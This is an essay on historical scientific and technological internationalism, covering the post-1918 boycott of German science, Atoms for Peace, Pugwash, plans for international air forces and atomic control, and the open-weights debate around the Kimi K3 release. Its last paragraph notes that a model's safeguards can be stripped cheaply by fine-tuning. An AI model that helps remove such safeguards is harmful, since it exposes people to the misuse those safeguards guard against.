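# Scientific and Technological Internationalism in Debates on Open AI

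## The ideal of international science and its record

Scientific internationalism and technological internationalism are ideas about how knowledge and machines might bring peace between states. The history of nuclear fission shows the difference. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons break uranium into much lighter elements. Publication left anyone free to use the finding, and within weeks physicists in several countries had confirmed it. In 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage the plants that could turn the discovery into bombs, so that no state could use them alone.

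Scientific internationalism is the view that science is by nature shared across borders, and that exchange among scientists serves knowledge and peace. Technological internationalism is the historian Waqar Zaidi's term for the belief that powerful machines, run by experts in international bodies, could create and enforce a peaceful world order. This belief was strongest between 1920 and 1950. In current debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the case for publishing a model's parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it, draws on the openness of science. Proposals for an international authority over the strongest models look more like the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.

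### What the ideal claims

Scientific internationalism combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that scientific findings hold across borders, so a finding made in Berlin also holds in Boston. Repeating the experiment in Boston would test this. Another is that open exchange speeds up research and helps correct its errors. Researchers could test this by studying what happens to scientists who are cut off from colleagues abroad, preferably by comparing them with similar scientists nearby who are not.

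The boldest claim for international science is that contact among scientists builds trust between their states. Better evidence for this would be a government that accepted an inspection, or gave up a weapon, because of what its scientists had learned abroad. It would also support the claim if scientists kept their ties when their governments fell out. Scientists' warm memories of conferences are poor evidence. The claim has had serious backers. In 1944, as the historian Simone Turchetti recounts, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant urged the Secretary of War to consider "free interchange of scientific information" as a way to remove the threat atomic bombs posed to peace.

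The sociologist Robert Merton gave the claims about truth and research their best-known form in 1942, when he described the norms scientists hold one another to. Universalism requires them to judge a result by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race, religion or class of the person reporting it. Common ownership, which Merton called "communism", makes findings the property of the whole community. Discoverers receive credit for their findings but do not control them, and keeping them secret violates the norm. Somsen (2008), in *A History of Universalism*, notes that Merton formulated the norms in opposition to "Aryan physics", the Nazi idea of a racially German science. Both norms concern scientists' obligations to each other, so a state whose scientists obey them will not necessarily get on better with its neighbours.

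### What "international" has meant

Somsen traces the ideal from the Enlightenment to the early Cold War and finds that people used the same words for rather different things. Eighteenth-century scholars spoke of a Republic of Letters, a community of learned people who put their loyalty to it above religion, family and nation. Britain and France were at war for much of the century, but their academies kept electing honorary members from the other side. The Royal Society even elected the ambassadors of Morocco and Tripoli. The Republic routinely excluded women, Jews and other religious minorities, but it seldom excluded people because of their nationality.

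Napoleon made French science more nationalistic. He designed medals and even uniforms for scientists and counted their discoveries towards the nation's glory. When the British naturalist Joseph Banks pleaded for the release of a French colleague, arguing that the man was a naturalist, he was thanked for supporting the French cause.

By 1900 this kind of scientific nationalism was common, and international organisation had grown alongside it. Scientists founded twenty-three international unions between 1860 and 1899. Somsen sees the two as compatible, because a country can claim to lead the world in chemistry only if foreigners agree on what good chemistry is. Countries that took pride in their science therefore needed international bodies to compare their achievements. He borrows the historian Paul Forman's comparison to the Olympic Games, where athletes from different countries fraternise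 but the winners are honoured under their national flags.

Between the world wars, a mostly left-wing group of writers and scientists turned against the Olympic model. They valued science as a tool for solving social problems and regarded nationalism as a tribal leftover. H. G. Wells hoped that scientific education would dissolve nations into a World State, and the British scientist J. D. Bernal held that science is in essence communism. After 1945 the meaning of international science narrowed again. Historians such as Herbert Butterfield, reacting against Bernal's generation, described modern science as a creation of Western Europe alone. One of their successors, Charles Gillispie, doubted that "the East" could be trusted with the atomic products of science.

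Somsen studies how scientists and historians thought about science. Their views cannot settle whether international exchange achieved what its supporters expected, but they help explain how scientists could quarrel so bitterly after 1914 while all still claiming to be internationalists.

### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, ninety-three German intellectuals, fourteen of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. The manifesto offended British and French scholars, who were patriotic themselves, because it denied war crimes that they considered established fact. Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegations from twelve Allied nations set up a new governing body for world science, the International Research Council. The historian Robert Fox describes the exclusion of the defeated powers as its guiding principle. According to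 *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013), the Allied academies also wanted to keep German scientists, publications and the German language from regaining their prewar dominance.

Some scientists dissented from the Council's ban. Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace* describes an informal agreement that kept the new physics union more or less dormant until it could admit Germans. But the Council lifted the ban only in June 1926, after neutral academies had lobbied for years and the Locarno treaties had begun to reconcile the governments. In this case, most scientists seem to have followed the diplomats.

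The German academies then declined the invitation. The chemist Fritz Haber complained that it was "of the same form as that which has been sent to Siam". Germany no longer led the world politically or economically, he said, but it still claimed a leading place in science and wanted that claim acknowledged. In the conclusion of *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, Krige (2006) quotes Forman's 1973 article on the physicists of Weimar Germany, which explains why nobody involved need have felt any contradiction. On the classical view Forman reconstructs, the honour a scientist wins passes automatically to the nation, so a scientist never has to choose between science and patriotism. Foreign recognition was therefore a national asset, one of the few Germany had left after 1918.

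The episode, then, counts against the political claim but gives much more support to the claim about research. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured what the war and the boycott did to scientific work. Entry stamps in Harvard's library show that a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from roughly half as late as 1925. Relative to citations of work from their own side, scientists' citations of recent research from the enemy camp dropped by about 85%. Citations of the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, as they would have if scientists had been avoiding enemy work for political reasons, which suggests that they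 had not seen the new research.

The most telling comparison is between American biochemists, who had relied on frontier research from abroad, and American biologists, who had relied on frontier research from home. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the top 1% of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. The result holds when Iaria and colleagues exclude the chemists, who did the most weapons work.

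This is strong evidence for a historical question, but the estimates cover the whole period after 1914, so they cannot separate the effect of the boycott from that of the earlier fighting. They also measure only how much scientists produced, so they don't show whether exchange also catches mistakes.

### Atoms for Peace

The Cold War was a different test of the ideal, because a government promoted exchange as policy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give fissionable material to a new United Nations agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Meanwhile, his administration was building more nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile grew from 841 in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960.

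Krige traces the method of Atoms for Peace to a smaller scheme, begun in 1947, in which the US Atomic Energy Commission shipped radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements, useful in research and therapy) to laboratories abroad. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, thought this naive and stopped a small shipment of phosphorus-32 to Helsinki because he feared it would reach the Soviets. The other four argued that openness would itself provide security. Recipients had to apply through the State Department, report on their work every six months, publish it where they could, and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit and ask questions. Most of these conditions were normal scientific courtesy, but they also let Washington see what foreign laboratories were doing with the material. The commissioners also expected American industry to exploit the published findings faster than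 anyone else.

A 1950 report to the State Department made the double purpose explicit. Its classified appendix recommended that American scientists gather intelligence informally, through "free and open discussion" of the science at congresses and with personal contacts. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who sat on the panel that drafted it, later helped plan the showpiece of Atoms for Peace, a conference in Geneva in August 1955.

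More than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries attended the conference. The Americans flew in a small working reactor, let qualified visitors run it, and sold it to Switzerland afterwards. Soviet and American researchers talked somewhat freely about reactors for the first time since the war, and by several accounts they liked each other. The Americans were surprised at how good the Soviets were. Vladimir Veksler's description of a huge new Soviet accelerator so disturbed the physicist Frederick Seitz that he called for a Defense Department programme in high-energy physics, and Congressman Melvin Price came home warning that America was training too few scientists and engineers.

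Geneva thus corrected the widespread American belief that Soviet science was backward, and doing so intensified the competition. Better information about a rival and greater trust in it are separate benefits, which the ideal of international science tends to conflate. Krige calls this kind of exchange "at once a window and a probe". However, his evidence comes mostly from the American side, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how the Soviet authorities used what their scientists learned.

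### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences seem at first to be a purer case, because governments did not run them. They grew out of Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, held in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* (2023), Zaidi, the historian who named technological internationalism, uses the papers of Eaton and the physicist Joseph Rotblat to show how Eaton and the scientists parted ways.

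Eaton had been inviting thinkers of all kinds to Pugwash since 1955, and he wanted philosophers and historians to join the scientists. He also criticised American foreign policy, said on television that the FBI was like the Gestapo, and in September 1959 urged the scientists to endorse the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American in the group, refused. He replied that the conferences could bring both blocs together only through "self-restraint in public statements", and that they should not waste their influence on political pronouncements.

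Rabinowitch's position was also political. He thought immediate disarmament was unrealistic and wanted cooperation and trust to come first, which was close to mainstream American opinion at the time. Zaidi argues that the leadership presented this position as the natural outlook of scientists and Eaton's as mere politics. In June 1960 the organising committee resolved to write "a true history of Pugwash" to correct the impression that Eaton had founded the movement. Three American members then told the newspapers that the conferences were a "spontaneous, independent, and nonpartisan activity of scientists".

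The organisers of the 1957 Pugwash conference left Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist, off the list of participants to make the meeting look more centrist. The usual count is therefore twenty-two, although twenty-three people took part. The twenty-two included a law professor and a psychiatrist. In *The early days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat credits the philosopher Bertrand Russell with starting the movement. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn told the committee in 1960 that if Eaton distorted the truth about the conferences, so did their leaders when they presented them as purely scientific.

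Rabinowitch also had practical reasons for caution. The Ford Foundation had already turned the group down, partly because it considered the group too political, and in 1961 a Senate subcommittee accused the conferences of serving communist ends. If the organisation had taken Eaton's line, it might have stayed candid but lost its American participants.

### Exchange between rivals

Defenders of scientific exchange can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that exchange may be useful whatever a state's reasons for allowing it. The American biochemists who lost touch with foreign research after 1914 had gained from it before the war, although many of their German colleagues published for the glory of Germany. Fabian Waldinger, who helped to measure the loss, argues in LMU's *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved* that stand-alone national strategies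 do not work in academia. Defenders can make a similar case for surveillance. A government that can see what a foreign laboratory does with the isotopes it supplies has less reason to assume the worst, and without the six-monthly reports and the visits there might have been no shipments.

International bodies can also accommodate rivalry and survive. Lalli and Navarro record that the People's Republic of China rejoined the international physics union in 1984, after the union removed the word "nation" from its membership rules.

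By the same argument, Pugwash's closeness to governments was its main strength. By 1961 senior scientific advisers to the Kennedy administration were attending, and they could pass what they heard from Soviet colleagues to people with power. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* credits the conferences with contributing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An organisation's account of its own success should be treated with caution, but historians partly agree. Zaidi notes that scholars give the conferences a real role in arms control, and Wunderle, in *The International Conferences on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, argues that nuclear scientists who favoured cooperation gained influence over political decisions between 1955 and 1963. It is harder to say how much the conferences contributed to the treaties, since the governments had strong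 reasons of their own to sign.

This more limited defence is that rivals can sometimes trade knowledge to mutual advantage, for as long as each thinks the terms suit it. It drops the claim that exchange will make states less national in their aims.

The case for international science is also stronger for findings than for equipment. Critics of Atoms for Peace have long complained that civil reactors and training helped poorer countries towards the bomb. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) uses the case of Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that such help may often have hampered weapons programmes by empowering the scientists they depended on. Hymans builds on Albert Hirschman's theory that discontented members of an organisation can leave, protest or stay loyal, and scientists with contacts abroad find it easier to leave. Yugoslavia is only one case, so it cannot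 settle the question for other countries. Whatever their effect on weapons, the reactors came with conditions that physics journals do not impose on their readers. Krige observes that the United States promoted a type that ran on enriched uranium, which left recipients dependent on a supplier for fuel and subject to safeguards.

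## Placing aircraft and atomic energy under international bodies

The countries that received American reactors under Atoms for Peace had to accept safeguards, but they ran the reactors themselves. The technological internationalists of Britain and the United States had wanted to take the most dangerous machines out of national control altogether. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the first history of this movement, treats its plans for aviation and atomic energy as one continuous body of thought.

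Technological internationalists wanted to place aircraft and atomic energy under international bodies rather than ban them. They expected both to bring prosperity, and they thought an organisation holding the most powerful weapons could make states obey international law. In the plans for aviation, an international airline would carry the world's trade and an international air force would keep the peace.

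### The argument

The reasoning started from trade and travel. In the book's first chapter, *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, Zaidi traces four decades of writing on international relations about the idea that machines make nations depend on one another. The American diplomat Paul Reinsch argued in 1911 that modern invention and science had made the world a unit. He and others pointed to the Universal Postal Union as a sign that the railway and the telegraph were already forcing governments to set up common institutions.

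After the First World War, internationalists also argued that science had made war ruinous. The industry that connected countries now also produced aircraft and poison gas, which could destroy cities and seemed to favour whoever attacked first.

Internationalists explained this with what the American sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag, the idea that inventions change faster than the habits and institutions that have to cope with them. On this view, nation-states and old-fashioned diplomats were leftovers from a slower age. *Frankenstein and his Monster*, a pamphlet about bombing, locates the crime in "the total lack of international control" and does not call the airman, the scientist or the politician a criminal.

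Zaidi notes that the idea of cultural lag was useful to internationalists in debate. When doubters pointed to how badly governments got on as evidence that the world was not uniting, internationalists could reply that politics had not caught up yet. This also made the theory hard to refute, since peace counted as evidence that machines were uniting the world and war as evidence that politicians were behind the times.

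The proposed remedy was to put the machines under the control of experts in an international body. The political scientist H. R. G. Greaves argued in 1931 that the League of Nations' technical committees worked well because their members kept to technical questions and left politics alone. H. G. Wells went further in a bestselling 1933 novel in which a small group of aviators ends up ruling the world. E-IR, an international relations website, compares Zaidi's book with Jens Steffek's history of "technocratic internationalism", the project of shifting attention from the politics of world order to its technical side. By 1936 Alfred Zimmern, who had once believed in the League's experts, had concluded that hopes of removing "high politics" in this way were unfounded.

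Zaidi stresses that technological internationalists imagined their governing bodies as military organisations as well as expert ones. He connects this to "liberal militarism", the belief that advanced weapons could win wars abroad without casualties or a militarised society at home. Supporters called the use of these weapons policing, by analogy with domestic police. They drew partly on colonial experience. Britain's air force was already keeping order in Iraq, and Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, thought an international force could take over such work.

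The American lawyer John Bassett Moore, a former judge on the international court, challenged the starting premise in 1933. He wrote that the First World War had not begun as a local war, and that many local wars since then had stayed local. The French and the Germans had lived side by side for centuries and needed no device to bring them into contact. The historian James Shotwell replied that opponents like Moore had a conservative outlook and did not grasp how science had changed the world. His reply does not address the French and German example, which shows that neighbours in close contact can still fight. Moore's objection was weaker against the claim about war, because bombers could ruin a city whether or not the telegraph made nations friendlier, and the plans for aircraft relied mostly on the fear of bombing.

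### Aircraft

In March 1922 P. R. C. Groves, until recently Britain's air representative at the League, described in The Times how thousands of bombers would strike an enemy's cities as soon as the next war began. The expected result was a "knock-out blow", in which terrified civilians would force their government to surrender within days or weeks. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, argues that this theory, combined with the older liberal faith in international law, made an international air force remarkably popular in Britain. Stanley Baldwin is remembered for warning Parliament in November 1932 that "The bomber will always get through", but in the same speech he also spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

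David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP, was the most persistent British advocate of a world police. In 1930 he set out a principle he called the differentiation of weapons, under which states would cede the new scientific weapons to an international organisation and keep the older, less effective ones. He argued that war would then become pointless, because no state could beat the world police. The force therefore had to be stronger than any possible enemy, including countries outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union. Davies also wanted the League to have sole command of the force, to protect only the states that contributed to it, and to keep out of their domestic affairs.

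The French government proposed a plan of this kind at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. Historians call it the Tardieu Plan, after André Tardieu, the minister who presented it. In *Technological Internationalism*, a short account for his publisher's website, Zaidi (2021) describes the pattern of the proposals made around the conference. States would keep only light aircraft and give their bombers and large airliners to the League, which would run its own air force and airline.

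These plans covered airliners because of convertibility, the ease with which civil aircraft can be put to military use. Groves pointed out in 1922 that a country with no bombers could still load bombs into its airliners. If every state scrapped its air force, the state with the biggest airline would become the strongest air power, and Britain's airlines were weak by continental standards. By the 1930s, nearly everyone who wanted to internationalise air forces also wanted to internationalise airlines.

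Holman describes two British schemes in detail. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, proposed in 1934 that the League should recruit and pay a single air force of about a thousand aircraft, costing a fifth of what Europe was spending on its national air forces. It would be based in smaller countries such as Sweden, so that no powerful government could seize its bases. The force would fly only fighters. Noel Baker thought ordinary air defence was hopeless, but he expected fighters to be enough once states had disbanded their air forces, because the worst they would face was converted airliners.

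A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed starting with the airlines. A corporation called World Airways would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world, and no country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. Because the corporation could not insure its property against war, the committee hoped that ordinary shareholders would have a financial interest in peace, even between distant countries.

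Both schemes were meant to remove the danger that civil aircraft could be converted into bombers, but both also relied on such conversion as a last resort. If an aggressor kept attacking cities despite every warning, Noel Baker expected the League to mobilise the world's civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until the attacks stopped. Under Griffin's scheme, a two-thirds majority of governments could order the airline's fleet into action.

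The plans also assumed that the major powers would join. By 1937 Germany and Italy were clearly not going to, so L. E. O. Charlton, a former RAF officer, called for an international police force of some 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. A police force of that size looks much like another competitor in an arms race.

J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that Europe, at least, would have to federate before it could have a common air force, because nations would not let the League decide questions of war and peace. Davies answered that members of the League had already given up the right to go to war except under certain conditions, so they would be surrendering nothing new. He had a point about the law, but handing over its bombers would bind a state more tightly than a promise, because it could not easily get them back. Spaight's objection applies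 equally to the atomic plans of 1946.

The idea survived the Second World War in a weaker form. According to *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, the Allies included an international air force in their plans for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. Under Article 45 of the UN Charter, members are to keep national air contingents ready for joint action. This was much less than the single force Noel Baker wanted, and the UN never put even this into practice.

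In November 1944, Allied and neutral states met in Chicago to settle the rules for postwar civil aviation. Australia and New Zealand asked for a world air authority that would control the main international routes and own the aircraft that flew on them. The New Zealand newspaper The Southland Times, in *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), called these proposals idealistic and observed that they came from countries "relatively weak in air power", which had the most to gain. It also noted that the Soviet Union was absent and that the delegates' views were too far apart for a real compromise. The United States, which had by far the strongest airlines, wanted airlines to compete. The resulting convention confirmed each state's sovereignty over its own airspace, left aircraft in the hands of governments and companies, and set up an organisation for technical standards, now the International Civil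 Aviation Organization.

### Atomic energy

After August 1945 internationalists turned from aircraft to the atomic bomb. This time the United States, the state with the most to lose, made the proposal. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. A panel of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting, and the committee finished its report in March.

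*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rival proposals. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that inspection alone would fail. An inspector in a national uranium plant has to work out what the owners intend to do with the product, which is hard when the same material can fuel a power station or a bomb. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, with a monopoly on every activity that had a military application. The Authority would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and production plants. Any state that built such a plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for.

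States would keep the safer activities, such as running power stations, under licence and inspection. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless for explosives. It would also research peaceful and military uses of atomic energy, so that no national laboratory could overtake it. Its plants would be spread among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

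President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN, and Baruch rewrote it. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. Permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their power to veto decisions on atomic questions. The plan also left much of the mining and refining to private companies, and began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union would thus have revealed its secrets before the United States gave up anything important, and the United States could have abandoned the process partway with little loss.

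Five days later, by Zaidi and Dafoe's dating, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each government wanted the other to go first, and neither plan gave the side that went first much protection if the other cheated. Baruch spent most of his effort on the veto, which several American critics thought mattered little because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it under any voting rule. In December 1946 the plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

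Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust and conflicting interests would each have been enough to cause the failure. They look at how the plans were made to draw lessons for other powerful technologies, including AI. They caution that this is a single case, that historians know far less about the Soviet side, and that private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology.

One of their lessons is that a proposal can become official policy even when many of the people in charge of it don't want it to succeed. International control of atomic energy became American policy partly because hard-headed officials backed it, but many of them wanted something else. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the Acheson-Lilienthal committee in part to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker plan, because they expected America to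 dominate in atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Secrecy made American officials' judgment worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Even the generals were poorly informed about the American stockpile. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. When news of Soviet spying broke in February 1946, international control lost much of its public support.

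The record on expertise is mixed. The plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report could hardly have existed without Oppenheimer, because nobody else working on it knew much about atomic energy. But the scientists had no say in the choice of Baruch and no effective response to it. And denaturing, which Oppenheimer had suggested, did not work. Even according to the report, a skilled state could reverse it, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Oppenheimer's technical mistake undermined the distinction between safe and dangerous activities, on which the whole plan depended.

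Lilienthal later gave up on the idea. In lectures at Princeton in February 1963, which Zaidi uses to open his book, he said that he and his colleagues had been "obsessed with the idea of a Single Solution for the Atom". He said they had assumed that such an enormous bomb needed an equally sweeping political answer, and had let that idea crowd out ordinary problems of foreign policy. Zaidi accepts that the plans failed but thinks Lilienthal remembered them as more uniform than they were. Lilienthal had still identified a real gap in the reasoning, because a revolutionary weapon raises the stakes without ensuring that governments will accept a revolutionary remedy.

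### The two internationalisms compared

The index of Zaidi's book has no entry for scientific internationalism, so a comparison of technological and scientific internationalism has to draw on Zaidi for the first and on historians of science such as Somsen and Krige for the second.

| | Scientific internationalism | Technological internationalism |
|---|---|---|
| What countries share | Findings, methods and contact between researchers | Control of machines, materials and weapons |
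| Who acts | Scientists, through journals, congresses and unions | Experts employed by a body with authority over states |
| Secrecy | Breaks the norms of science | Wrong for states, though the body may restrict dangerous know-how |
| Force | No part in the ideal | Stops states that break the rules |
| How peace follows | Contact builds trust, which spreads to governments | No state can hope to defeat the body that holds the strongest weapons |

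Merton's norm of common ownership and international control differ most on what to do with knowledge. The norm gives every scientist a claim on every finding, whereas under international control the governing body would police the flow of scientific and technical know-how between and within states. An Atomic Development Authority might have ended national secrets, but it would have had reasons to keep some information secret itself.

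Scientific exchange can survive distrust between governments, as it did at Geneva in 1955, because each side gives up little. International control needs a great deal of trust at the start, because states must give up the means of defending themselves. Its supporters hoped that a strong enough international police force would make trust unnecessary, but creating that force would itself have required trust.

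Many atomic scientists wanted both open science and international control. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to seek international control, in a memorandum that combined a full exchange of information and cooperation among scientists with some "guarantee of common security". Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945 began with openness. A UN agency would first spread basic research and give scientists free access to it. Inspectors would then begin work while states gradually shared their more practical secrets, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Openness was a low-risk first step that would show whether the Soviets could be trusted with the riskier later ones. Scientists campaigning against the idea of an "atomic secret" similarly told the public that the basic physics was already known everywhere, and concluded that the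 world had to control the materials and the factories.

The scientists' openness also weakened them politically, because their international ties made them suspect just as they were asking for international control. Churchill thought Bohr was close to "mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. *The Cambridge History of Science* describes how, after 1940, security rules closed off atomic physics and critics attacked the universalist habits of science as unpatriotic.

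Histories of the period usually treat these scientists as the leading figures and the bomb as their motive. Zaidi argues that this leaves out twenty years of preparation, in which internationalists had learned to respond to a terrifying weapon, the aeroplane, by calling for a world authority. Zaidi's chapter *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021) presents the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans as two of several plans. The scientists competed for attention with the World Federalists, the United Nations Association and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Shotwell, who had earlier supported an international air force, worked on atomic energy. In Britain, the New Commonwealth Society, which Davies had founded in 1932 to campaign for a world police, also took up atomic control.

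This continuity is good evidence that the scientists did not invent international control, but weaker evidence about who shaped the plan that reached the United Nations, since Oppenheimer drafted most of the report behind it. Internationalists had been asking for a world authority since the 1920s, but the 1946 plan needed a physicist to specify which mines and plants the authority would have to own.

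## Sharing AI model weights as international science

The 1946 plan concentrated on mines and plants because the basic physics of fission had already been published. The weights of an AI model are harder to classify. They are the billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. They resemble a scientific finding because they hold much of what the model has learned, but they are also the component that the model uses to produce its answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights.

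Supporters of open weights mostly talk about innovation, security and national leadership rather than scientific or technological internationalism. Comparing their case with Merton's norms or the atomic plans is therefore an interpretation of the debate, not a position either side takes.

### The argument for publishing weights

The argument for sharing model weights starts from the belief that knowledge does more good when people share it. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations signed in July 2026, credits open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" for American engineers. By August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

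Supporters also argue that wide access to models allows outside checks and prevents monopoly. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that anyone can examine an open system, while only a closed model's developers can see its inner workings. Brookings also warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers come to dominate American AI. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shares this concern. In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he objects to a few firms deciding who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models carry.

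The norms of science apply here only if releasing weights is a form of publishing. The newsletter Interconnected reports that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested a legal view close to this, that downloading an open model could count as a transfer of "information", which American transaction controls exempt. Chinese policy also links open-source work to publishing. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a recent government document encourages academic organisations to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess scholars.

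If all these premises hold, a developer that keeps its weights private is like Merton's scientist who keeps a result secret. The argument depends mostly on the claim about publishing, and a single release is enough to show where that claim is weak.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, and ahead of the others the company tested.

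Besides the weights, Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of software that had supported the model's training, including a sandbox for training agents, as 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*. Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, anyone may copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, but large businesses face conditions. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

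The licence covers weights, configuration files, code and documentation, but not the data Moonshot trained K3 on. Moonshot also offered no small versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with smaller versions that ran on a home computer. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) points out that most people who "ran DeepSeek" at home were running those. According to the same article, K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill the memory of at least 25 Mac minis, which still could not run it at a useful speed.

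For K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that the hardware costs about 17 million yuan, well over two million dollars, and draws nearly 45 kilowatts. In practice, then, only cloud companies, large firms and well-equipped laboratories can run K3 themselves. Others could pay to use it through one of the seven providers selling access on the day the weights appeared.

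Outsiders have already learned things from K3 that they could not have learned from a closed model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had registered a prediction about how leading models divide their layers between a compressed memory, which uses fewer computing resources, and full access to all earlier text. K3's configuration file shows full access in 24 of 93 layers, just above the predicted range.

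Other developers and researchers have also taken up Moonshot's methods. K3's compressed memory relies on a technique called Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size and corrects it as new text arrives. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports testing the technique in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, gaining roughly 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics, and adopting it for the AliceAI model. *Complex KDA* (2026), which had Swiss, German and European Union funding, studies and extends the technique. This is international science in the traditional sense, but a method can be shared in an ordinary paper, and the AliceAI developers did not need K3's weights to use this one.

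### Is a weight file a publication?

Landay objects that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the work. Users can download the model and keep private data away from the developer, he says, but they can't see what went into the model or why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model," he says. "That's open distribution." He wants developers to release the code, the tooling, and the training data, or at least an auditable account of the data. Without the data, researchers cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations.

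K3 meets part of this standard because Moonshot published its technical report and training software. But an outsider who doubts Moonshot's account of how it trained K3 cannot retrain the model and compare the results. Checking the finished model is useful, but it is much less than the scientists Merton described expected of each other.

The other difficulty is that weights are ready to use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that open models come with "no undo button", since anyone can copy the files indefinitely. Hahn and Strassmann could not have recalled their paper on fission either, so this alone does not separate weights from science. But a reader of their paper still needed years of work and an industry before the finding could hurt anyone, whereas a model works as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable hardware.

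Users can also change what a model does. Özcan and colleagues describe how people can strip out a model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage. The air planners of the 1930s worried about the same kind of convertibility in airliners, but a model is far easier to copy than an airliner.

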